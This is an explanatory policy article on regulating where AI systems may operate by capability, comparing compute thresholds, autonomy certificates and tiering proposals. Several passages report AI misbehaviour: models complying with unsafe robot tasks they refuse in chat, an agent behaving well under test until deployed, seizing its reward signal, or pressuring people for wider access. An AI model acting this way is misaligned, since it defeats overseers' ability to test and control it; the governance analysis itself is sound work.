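# Regulating where AI systems may operate according to their capability

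## What it means to tie a place of operation to a capability level

Some rules limit where an artificial intelligence (AI) system may operate according to how capable it is. Such rules, or similar ones, already govern drones, self-driving cars and medical devices, and several AI companies have included them in their own safety policies. The rules differ considerably in legal form.

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can run on a server in Virginia and still reach a mailbox in Lyon and a forklift in Osaka. A rule that names only the building or country where the system runs therefore misses most of what matters. A more useful unit is the deployment surface, the place where an AI system interacts with the world. It consists of the device the system runs in, the actuators it can drive (parts such as motors, valves or infusion pumps that turn a computer's output into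 physical action), the networks it can reach, and the permissions it holds.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances, the resources or channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, which determine what the system may do with them. A system might have technical access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. It might also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect. The distinction matters when drafting rules because removing an affordance removes the channel itself, while withholding a permission leaves the channel in place and relies on a safeguard to block the prohibited use.

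### One model in three settings

A firm might buy access to a single language model and use it in a chat window, an email agent and a warehouse robot.

| | Chat window | Email agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | A server and the user's screen | A server linked to the firm's mail system | A mobile robot with cameras |
| Actuators | None | None | Wheels, arm, gripper |
| Network access | None beyond the chat | The mailbox, and through it anyone with an address | The site network and stock database |
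| Permissions | Return text | Read and send, but not delete | Move in marked aisles, lift set loads |
| What a bad output becomes | A sentence that a person may act on | A message that has already left | A pallet on someone's foot |

The model is identical in all three columns, and so is its capability in the strict sense that Stix and colleagues use, meaning what the system can do under ideal conditions with enough resources. The surface determines how much of that capability the system can use. Text in a chat window can still lead to harm because people act on bad advice, but a person has to carry out the action. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) instead counts sensors and actuators as an addition to capability, called embodiment gain. Under either definition, a test of the model alone does not measure what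 the sensors and actuators add.

The setting also changes how a model behaves. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and varied only the interface. When a user asked in text for step-by-step instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of the time, depending on the type of control. Given a list of the objects, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples when they only had to describe their plan for the robot in text, but never when they controlled the arms, so missing information does not explain the drop. The experiment was small, with one wording per task, and another language model labelled the simulated runs. But the result held on real hardware,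 where six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the robot's grippers.

The effect also occurs in systems without a physical body. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test of 2,304 prompts, found that some models refused unsafe requests in chat but carried them out when they had a software tool to call. In some cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A regulator who approves a model on its chat behaviour has therefore checked only one of the settings in which it may operate.

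### Capability, autonomy and hazard

People who call an AI system "powerful" may mean its capability, its autonomy or its hazard. Capability is what the system can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Hazard is the harm that the place where it operates makes possible if something goes wrong. The three can differ widely in the same device. A pacemaker has almost no general ability, but it works for years without anyone approving each pulse, and its failure can kill.

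*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day and affect almost nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. A regulator can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring human approval at certain steps, without changing the model.

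However, approving an action does not make it easier to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a matter of the action and how hard it is to undo, regardless of who authorises it. A payment is as hard to recover when a clerk has approved it as when nobody has. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make the same point by comparing a change to stored program code, which a programmer can undo, with a control command to a chemical plant, which nobody can. They argue more broadly, in work developed at ExxonMobil, that a system's capability limits the freedom an organisation might grant it but does not entitle it to that freedom. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, applies the same reasoning to buildings. Being able to run itself in a warehouse does not authorise a robot to run itself in a care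 home, where the residents are frailer than warehouse staff and less able to step aside.

### Good enough to enter, or too powerful to enter

There are two opposite kinds of rule, depending on whether capability counts for or against a system. A minimum-competence rule opens a surface only to systems that have shown they are good enough for it. For example, a car may drive itself on a motorway only after passing set tests of motorway driving. A maximum-capability rule closes a surface to systems the rule-maker judges too powerful for it, or opens it to them only with extra safeguards. For example, a model that scores above a set line on hacking tests is not allowed open access to the internet.

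A minimum-competence rule is meant to prevent mistakes, while a maximum-capability rule is meant to prevent a system from competently doing harm, either because a malicious user directs it to or because it departs from its instructions. As a system improves, it becomes more likely to be admitted under the first rule and more likely to be excluded under the second.

A single surface may need both a capability floor and a capability ceiling. Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to adjust its infusion pumps. The model has to get doses right, so the hospital needs a floor to exclude models that can't. But a model with enough general ability to reason about doses may well also be able to write code and probe the hospital's network, so the hospital also needs either a ceiling on that ability or a pump with no network link.

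What the floor measures matters too. In the robot experiment by Sun and colleagues, the models complied with the burner instruction on the physical robot in 174 runs without once mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite these dangers when asked in text. A test of manual skill would have missed this, and so would a ceiling on general capability. The floor would have to include recognising danger when operating that robot, with those cameras and those objects.

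A rule that sets its floor and its ceiling on one general scale of ability can end up excluding every system. A general-purpose model's useful and dangerous skills may rise together, so a model capable enough to meet the floor may already be above the ceiling. A drafter can avoid this by testing useful and dangerous skills separately, or by admitting systems above the ceiling with fewer affordances.

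### Regulating the model, the use, the company or the surface

The three main camps in the debate over AI law would regulate the model, its use, or the company that develops it. Less of the debate is about regulating where a system operates.

The first reason to regulate the model is that products get their abilities from it. A small number of developers build the models that a great many products rely on, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that those products can inherit a weakness in the base model. The British government leaves AI to sector regulators at the point of use. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie accepts that this works for some issues but also asks for compulsory testing of the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, favours a similar mix.

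The main difficulty is that the model accounts for less and less of what a finished system can do. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, Google's bug-hunting system and the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. It combined a model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. They claim that the model can no longer be the only lever, but concede that it remains an important one because most such feats have depended on models at or near the frontier.

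Those who would regulate the use reply that ability is the wrong thing to look at in the first place. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, imagine careful drivers easing large Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour, and inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are the greater danger. In the same way, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that never leaves the laboratory. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, goes further and would have the law judge what systems do in practice, with duties that grow with their impact, autonomy and exposure. (Stoica, a Berkeley professor, is also executive chairman of three technology companies, among them Databricks, and so has a stake in the matter.)

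The analogies are weaker than they seem. Many countries require a separate licence for heavy lorries and keep them off certain streets, which is a rule about capability and place. Stoica also accepts baseline qualifications for driving and medicine, which are in effect minimum-competence rules. The narrower point that capability alone is a poor guide to harm is still sound.

The third camp would regulate the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on use cover too much. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems could materially affect access to jobs or services. They think it might have covered a small firm that posted a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. They also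 argue that rules on use address some dangers too late, because a customer has little chance of noticing if training has left a model inclined to deceive. They object to rules on the model because these depend on technical markers, such as training compute, that go out of date.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any developer that spends, say, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, broadly capable AI. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. Much of the risk also lies outside any one model: a rival state may steal an algorithmic secret, an employee may sabotage safety systems, or the firm may run a model internally that it never releases. And a regulator who oversees the firm need not decide when a retuned or recombined model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product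 because it does not usually become riskier after it ships, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

They raise two objections themselves. The first is that firms might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. They answer that courts have long experience of looking through such arrangements and that very few firms are big enough to try. The second, harder objection is that a rule for the largest developers will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit to having no very good answer to this. Goemans and colleagues add that company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and that such rules may favour established firms or turn into box-ticking.

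The gap is even wider for rules on where AI systems may operate. A robot maker with a research budget of $20 million falls far below the threshold, and a rule about the developer's conduct does not cover a hospital's decision whether to connect a model to its pumps. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) reviewed American, EU and British policy in *Embodied AI* and judged that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from AI in physical bodies.

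A surface rule can bind whoever connects an AI system to a surface, whether that is the manufacturer, the hospital or the network operator. It is similar to a rule on use, but not the same. Stix and colleagues contrast two military systems that share an environment but differ in use, one transcribing archives and the other helping to select targets. Systems can also share a purpose but differ in surface, as when one stock-control assistant reports an empty shelf and another sends a forklift to fill it. An inspector can often check for a motor or a network link more easily than determine a system's purpose.

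Stix and colleagues would nonetheless leave capability out of the rule for now, which is a serious objection to tying a system's place of operation to its capability. They are concerned with loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers do not agree on which abilities could cause it, or at what level, whereas anyone can remove an unnecessary affordance today. But a limit that ignores capability treats a spam filter and a frontier agent alike. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to widen systems' access as they improve, and regulators would then most need a way to tell systems apart.

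The camps overlap, and hardly anyone in them wants regulation to have a single target. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would keep laws on frontier models separate from laws on deployment but let each refer to the other. A surface rule could work this way. The deployment law would name the surface and use the capability finding made under the frontier law.

### Two tests for any such limit

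Whichever form a limit takes, it has to pass two tests. Can anyone enforce it, and does it follow the risk?

Curl and Rozenshtein divide enforcement into three questions: whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency has the powers, expertise and budget to act, and whether the consequences deter violations. They stress that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the size of the penalty. That certainty varies a great deal between surfaces. An inspector can see that a machine has no arm, but a permission may be one line in a settings file that the operator can change after the inspector leaves. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it gives an illusion of oversight and burdens only those who comply.

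A limit tracks risk if it is stricter where the expected harm is greater. It can fail by keeping safe systems out of places where they would be useful, or by admitting dangerous ones because they score just below the threshold or because nobody thought to list the place where they operate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should be scrutinized and what can be measured.

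The tests conflict. A weight limit, a spending figure or a missing network cable is easy to check but crude. A limit that tracks harm closely depends on how people use the system and how it behaves once installed, which an inspector seldom sees. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same trade-off along the supply chain, where rules on chips and cloud computing are blunt, but rules on particular applications can be precise if someone can monitor them all.

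## Choosing the form of the rule: proposals for AI in general

Anyone drafting a limit on where AI systems may operate has to settle what to measure, what to restrict and who decides. Academics, research organisations and one oil company have proposed schemes for AI in general, rather than for drones or cars, and they disagree on all three points. Some would cap how independently a system acts. Others would cut its tools and network links regardless of its ability, or forbid developers from building certain systems.

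Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, which first appeared in 2012, bases its permit rules partly on which data a system uses. A system that consults only internal data needs no permit, and a permit is optional for one that also draws on outside sources such as the internet. Permits are compulsory at the top level, for systems that have long-term autonomy, copy and improve themselves, and exceed human intelligence.

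### Setting permission below capability

Zheng and colleagues' scheme grew out of ExxonMobil's internal reviews of AI projects. It gives each system two ratings. The capability level, from C1 to C5, records what the system can do. The allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, records how far the company lets it act without a person.

| Capability | What the system can do | Example | Highest autonomy | What people do at that autonomy level |
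|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Pattern-recognition model | A1 | Do the work, calling the agent for single tasks |
| C2 | Reason well enough to advise | Predictive maintenance | A2 | Give instructions, decide, and carry out every action |
| C3 | Plan, use tools and finish a task that a person has defined | Data analysis, some coding tools | A3 | Supervise, with the power to approve or reverse actions |
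| C4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Advanced coding agents | A4 | Set goals and limits, but approve no individual steps |
| C5 | Run a whole operation and adapt as it goes | Self-running supply chain | A5 | Set policy |

Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which limits the autonomy levels they may consider. If they rate it C4, they may consider any level up to A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given how much damage the agent could do, whether people can undo its actions, who would answer for a failure and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they try a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the company does not deploy the system until its developers have redesigned it.

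One deployed system repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent divides a request to find and fix gaps among specialised agents, which locate the gap, read the logs to find the cause and start a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialised agent is rated only C3, but Zheng and colleagues insist that reviewers rate the whole system, which is C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them. ExxonMobil nevertheless runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt downstream data. The company did not restrict it to A2 because staff can check the results and reverse the repairs.

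A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It is rated C3, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Both decisions depended on whether people could check and reverse the system's work, and a regulator could ask the same questions about any surface. The rest of the scheme is harder to turn into law. The company uses its own questionnaire to settle the decisive question of whether the risk is acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how the assigned levels vary between applications. The scheme is also purely a minimum-competence rule, since more capability can only widen the choice of autonomy levels.

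The wording of the levels could also mislead a drafter. An A1 agent may carry out a small task when someone calls it, whereas an A2 agent may only advise, so a law that allowed "A2 and below" in a hospital would allow some agents that carry out tasks. The same label can also mean different things in different schemes. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), A3 describes an agent that takes consequential actions on its own within set bounds, which is closer to Zheng and colleagues' A4.

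### Certifying how far an agent acts alone

Feng and colleagues, at the University of Washington, propose using an outside certifier. They define five autonomy levels by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at L2 a collaborator who shares it. At L3 the user is a consultant whose advice the agent seeks. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an observer who can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted this scale.

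An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the testing organisation METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

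The certificate has no fixed term. It lapses when the developer changes the agent's technical make-up or its environment, for example by adding a tool that can alter a database or by moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then apply again, though the issuer may process minor changes faster. An agent therefore needs a new certificate whenever it moves to a new deployment surface.

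But if a certificate lapses only when the developer makes a change, an agent that starts to perform badly for other reasons will keep it. Under *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, an agent earns a level of permission when its test scores reach a set standard. It drops automatically if repeat tests or evidence from live use show that it has fallen short, as might happen after a model upgrade. A regulator could combine the two by requiring a certificate before an agent may operate on a surface and withdrawing permission if its live results fall short.

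### If autonomy is a design choice, why measure capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, at all five levels of autonomy, from suggesting search terms to writing a complete economic report unaided. If they are right, a regulator could cap autonomy on each surface without having to measure capability, which is difficult.

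They are right about the setting, as ExxonMobil's data-repair system shows. But a cap that relies on human approval works only if people pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Still, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and mentions a setting that turns off all the requests.

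In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The company says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. But if the result holds, a law that reduces an agent's autonomy by requiring more approvals might not make anyone safer.

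People may also supervise in ways that an approval count misses. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. The level an inspector finds can also depend on the timing of the inspection. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, put business agents at L1 or L2 while customers were designing them, but at L3 to L5 once deployed.

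Capability matters too, because it determines how much an agent can do after a single approval. Feng and colleagues concede this when they judge that an L5 agent that can earn its own revenue poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

Their proposed test of autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it L5 if it reaches a set score. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its competence. A better model could raise an agent's rating even if the developer had not changed when the agent should consult people.

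A cap on autonomy can therefore be enough on its own where people can check an agent's work and undo its mistakes. Where they can't, the rule-maker also needs to know what the agent could do if the cap failed.

### Limits that do not wait for a capability test

Stix and colleagues would start with restrictions that need no capability score, because the thresholds for loss of control are still unsettled. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an AI system must be able to copy itself to escape control. Companies that set thresholds for AI research ability define them differently. There is also no agreed method for adding up several abilities that might be dangerous only in combination.

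They would first look at the deployment context, meaning what a system is used for and in what setting. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage and if complexity or lack of time would help the failure spread. Their list of high-stakes contexts includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. Whoever assesses the deployment should then trace how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ones that contain no AI. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

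The assessor next asks whether the task requires each affordance and what else that affordance would make possible. For instance, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials might allocate itself more computing power or widen its own access. Permissions are then cut to the minimum the task needs. An agent used only to sort incoming mail needs to read messages but not send them, so it loses the ability to send. Stix and colleagues would repeat the whole process at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

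They give two reasons why this may not last. The first is pressure to widen access as systems improve, since tight limits make a system less useful. The second is that more advanced systems may persuade or force people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee today.

The minimum access for a task depends on how the task is described, so the rule would also need someone other than the operator to approve the description. An operator who writes "manage the firm's correspondence" instead of "sort the mail" can justify much more access. The assessor would also have to list what an affordance makes possible, which depends on the system. The approach therefore removes the need for a precise capability threshold, but the assessor still needs a rough idea of what the system can do.

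### Measuring agency inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency, which they treat as separate from intelligence, in systems based on large language models (LLMs). They divide agency into three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. A highly intelligent model that gives up at the first obstacle would score low on persistence.

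Boddy and Joseph propose measuring each dimension inside the model. Developers would train a probe for each one, a simple statistical tool that reads the model's internal activity as it works. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push that activity. At chosen layers of the network, the software would replace the internal state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* the strength of the push. It would adjust *α* until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders" and argue that internal activity would be harder for an agent to fake than outputs.

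With such a scale, regulators could require tests before deployment and set a different limit for each domain. An agent in critical infrastructure might have to score low on rigidity and independence but high on persistence, so that it worked reliably, while a research assistant could be allowed more independence. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive domains. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that exceeded a fixed upper limit, whatever its domain.

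However, nobody can apply these limits or write the scores into law until the instrument exists, and for now the proposal is a research programme. The method builds on a 2024 study that used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user, including age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph expect the same technique to work for agency, but they present no experiment, give no figure for the ceiling, and say that the approach still needs empirical validation. Even with a working slider, an inspector would need access to the model's internals, and anyone running an open-weight model could remove the control.

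### Tiers and bans for the most capable systems

Anthony Aguirre (2025) would count how many of three properties a system has in strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, his essay for the Future of Life Institute, define these properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre credits the language model GPT-4 with generality alone, and the game-playing system MuZero with generality and intelligence.

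The requirements rise with the count:

- With none of the three, developers face no requirements.
- With one, they may train freely. Conditions on deployment depend on risk and use, and may include a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe.
- With two, they must register before training. Before deployment they need a safety case and independent audits, which national authorities must approve wherever people can use the model.
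- With all three, they need approval of a safety plan before training, and the finished system must have a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- Above 10²⁷ computing operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use, both training and deployment are forbidden until governments agree internationally to lift the cap.

Because the rule covers what someone could "easily" make a system do, a developer could not move a model down a tier just by adding an approval prompt that a customer can switch off. But the number of strong properties a system has is a poor guide to where it operates. A simple but independent warehouse robot and GPT-4 could both fall into the tier for one strong property, the robot because it acts independently and GPT-4 because it answers a wide range of questions. An inspector would still need separate rules for the warehouse and the chat window.

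In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) would stop some AI systems before they were deployed anywhere. The *Science* article, whose coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, concerns "long-term planning agents". In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Michael Cohen defined these as algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The central example is an advanced reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by pursuing a reward signal. Because people can withhold the reward, an agent that could take control of the signal would have a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

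Cohen does not think tests can show which agents would act on that incentive. An agent that recognises a test has good reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. Testers might fool weaker agents for years and still learn nothing about the first agent that recognises the test. If Cohen is right, neither an autonomy certificate nor ExxonMobil's kind of review could clear the most capable planning agents for any surface, because both depend on observing an agent's behaviour.

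Cohen and colleagues would therefore forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain capability, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. That threshold is hard to set. In the interview, Cohen suggested using a list of dangerous capabilities, or training compute as a crude stand-in, but gave only a loose range for the compute. Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people, accepted that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and wanted lawmakers to relax it once researchers could verify safety. The exemption may now cover few models, because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did for the chatbots of 2024, which Cohen described as weak reinforcement learners that drew their strength from imitating human text.

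One of Cohen's own designs is meant to make an agent safe through its surroundings. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room for a single session and pursues only the reward it can earn during that session. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so the agent would have no reason to influence the world outside, even if it understood how to. Because it does not plan for the long term, it should fall outside the ban. Cohen admits that this would be inconvenient for some applications, since the agent could not interact quickly with the rest of the economy.

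### Grading who may obtain a capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), written for the SAFE AI Foundation, proposes regulating the people and organisations that obtain a system. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 contains frontier systems, which developers could not publish for download. Only vetted organisations could use them, their activity would be logged, and the provider could cut off their access.

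An assessor would rate each system on four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its domain, and its declared use and safety record. The highest result decides the tier, so a developer can't lower a powerful model's tier by labelling it "educational". Toh and Jain also propose a ceiling above Tier 3, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, but they don't specify a number for it.

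One argument against publishing frontier models is that others can easily alter them. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, for less than $200. Testing the original model therefore reveals little about the copies in circulation, which the developer can't recall or correct.

The scheme works poorly for systems whose danger comes from where they operate. Suppose a water company installs a small, freely downloadable model to control its pumps. The domain would put the system in Tier 3, where downloading models is prohibited, but thousands of people may already have this model, so restricting access to it would be pointless. A surface rule would instead bind the water company and let students keep using the same model.

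Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers and that an international standards body publish the criteria. They accept that restricting frontier models concentrates power, that models leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect their scheme to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but not to end it.

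### The proposals compared

The proposals restrict different things, so a law could combine them. For example, a water regulator could apply Stix and colleagues' limits to every AI system in a treatment works and also require an autonomy certificate for any agent that can open a valve.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it restricts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability (C1 to C5), then risk and reversibility | How far a system may act alone | The company that deploys it |
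| Feng and colleagues | How much an agent involves its user | The highest autonomy level for a given agent and environment | An outside certifier: public agency, non-profit or company |
| Stix and colleagues | The stakes of the context and the needs of the task, not capability | Contexts, affordances and permissions | Policymakers, with no single authority named |
| Boddy and Joseph | Preference rigidity, independence and persistence, read inside the model | Agency in each domain, with a ceiling for all | Policymakers, with insurers setting prices |
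| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality, intelligence and compute | Training and deployment | National authorities, and governments jointly for the compute cap |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning, plus a stand-in for capability | Building the system, and the resources for it | Lawmakers, with treaties to cover other countries |
| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, domain, and declared use and safety | Who may obtain a system, and on what terms | Independent evaluators, under international criteria |

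## Measuring capability and drawing the line

Most of these proposals depend on rating what a system can do, and whoever drafts the rule has to decide what to base the rating on. They could use the amount of computation used to train the model, its scores on tests, experts' judgement of what it would help someone do, or its record in operation.

| Yardstick | When it is available | Main weakness | Most useful for |
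|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts, as a forecast | Reveals little about any particular skill | A first filter for ceilings |
| Test scores | Once there is a system to test | The test may not resemble the job | Floors and ceilings |
| Expert judgement | Once experts have studied the system | Experts disagree, and others can't easily repeat their work | Ceilings on misuse |
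| Record of operation | After long use | Comes too late for rare disasters | Floors |

A record of safe operation is good evidence that a warehouse robot is competent, but nobody would wait for a hacking model to carry out attacks before keeping it off an open network.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties as a result. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. That figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. No model on the market had reached it at the time of the order. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado sees no strong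 technical basis for either threshold.

Compute is an attractive measure because it is easy to count and developers can forecast it before there is a model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but the paper calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

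The number of models above each line is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be, in a list that ends in mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections count a base model and its retuned versions as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

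Outsiders often can't tell which side of a compute threshold a model is on. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate compute from the model's test scores, but these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimating compute this way also defeats the purpose of using compute as a substitute for tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's estimate based on the developer's comments about cost ranges from just above the EU threshold to the American one. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definition, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models the definition covers, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

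### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide to ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for *g* is about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At 10, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year. The same tenfold fall takes more than three years at 2 and seven months at 50.

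Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers often don't disclose their compute, few tests stay useful for long, and published estimates of the yearly gain in the early stage of training range from a factor of roughly 1.1 to 300. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate measured near the frontier may overstate how quickly the requirement falls for small models. A drafter can therefore rely on the direction of the trend but not on a precise rate.

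A developer can also copy ability from an existing model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026.

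OpenAI's models also show that more training compute does not always mean more ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the newer model took less compute to train than its predecessor, yet it performed better at tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as reasoning before it answers.

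Computation at run time further weakens the link between training computation and capability. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation at run time. None of the European, American and British threshold regimes that Ansari compares places any obligation on run-time computation.

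Tests for capability floors and ceilings should treat repeated attempts differently. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker needs only one success, so a test of whether a model exceeds a ceiling should allow many attempts. An infusion pump gives the patient the first dose the model chooses, so a test of whether a model meets a floor should count first attempts.

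*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. This reflects what a system can do better than training compute alone, but a regulator would have to choose the weights. The developer also wouldn't control the result, because a customer can run the same model on a problem for a second or a day. A surface rule could deal with this by limiting the run-time compute available to a system in a particular place.

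### Should the line go up or down?

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to oversee many models or raise the threshold. Maldonado wants to keep the category of covered models small and proposes that a federal agency regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the compute threshold must fall, because dangerous models will need less compute as efficiency improves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

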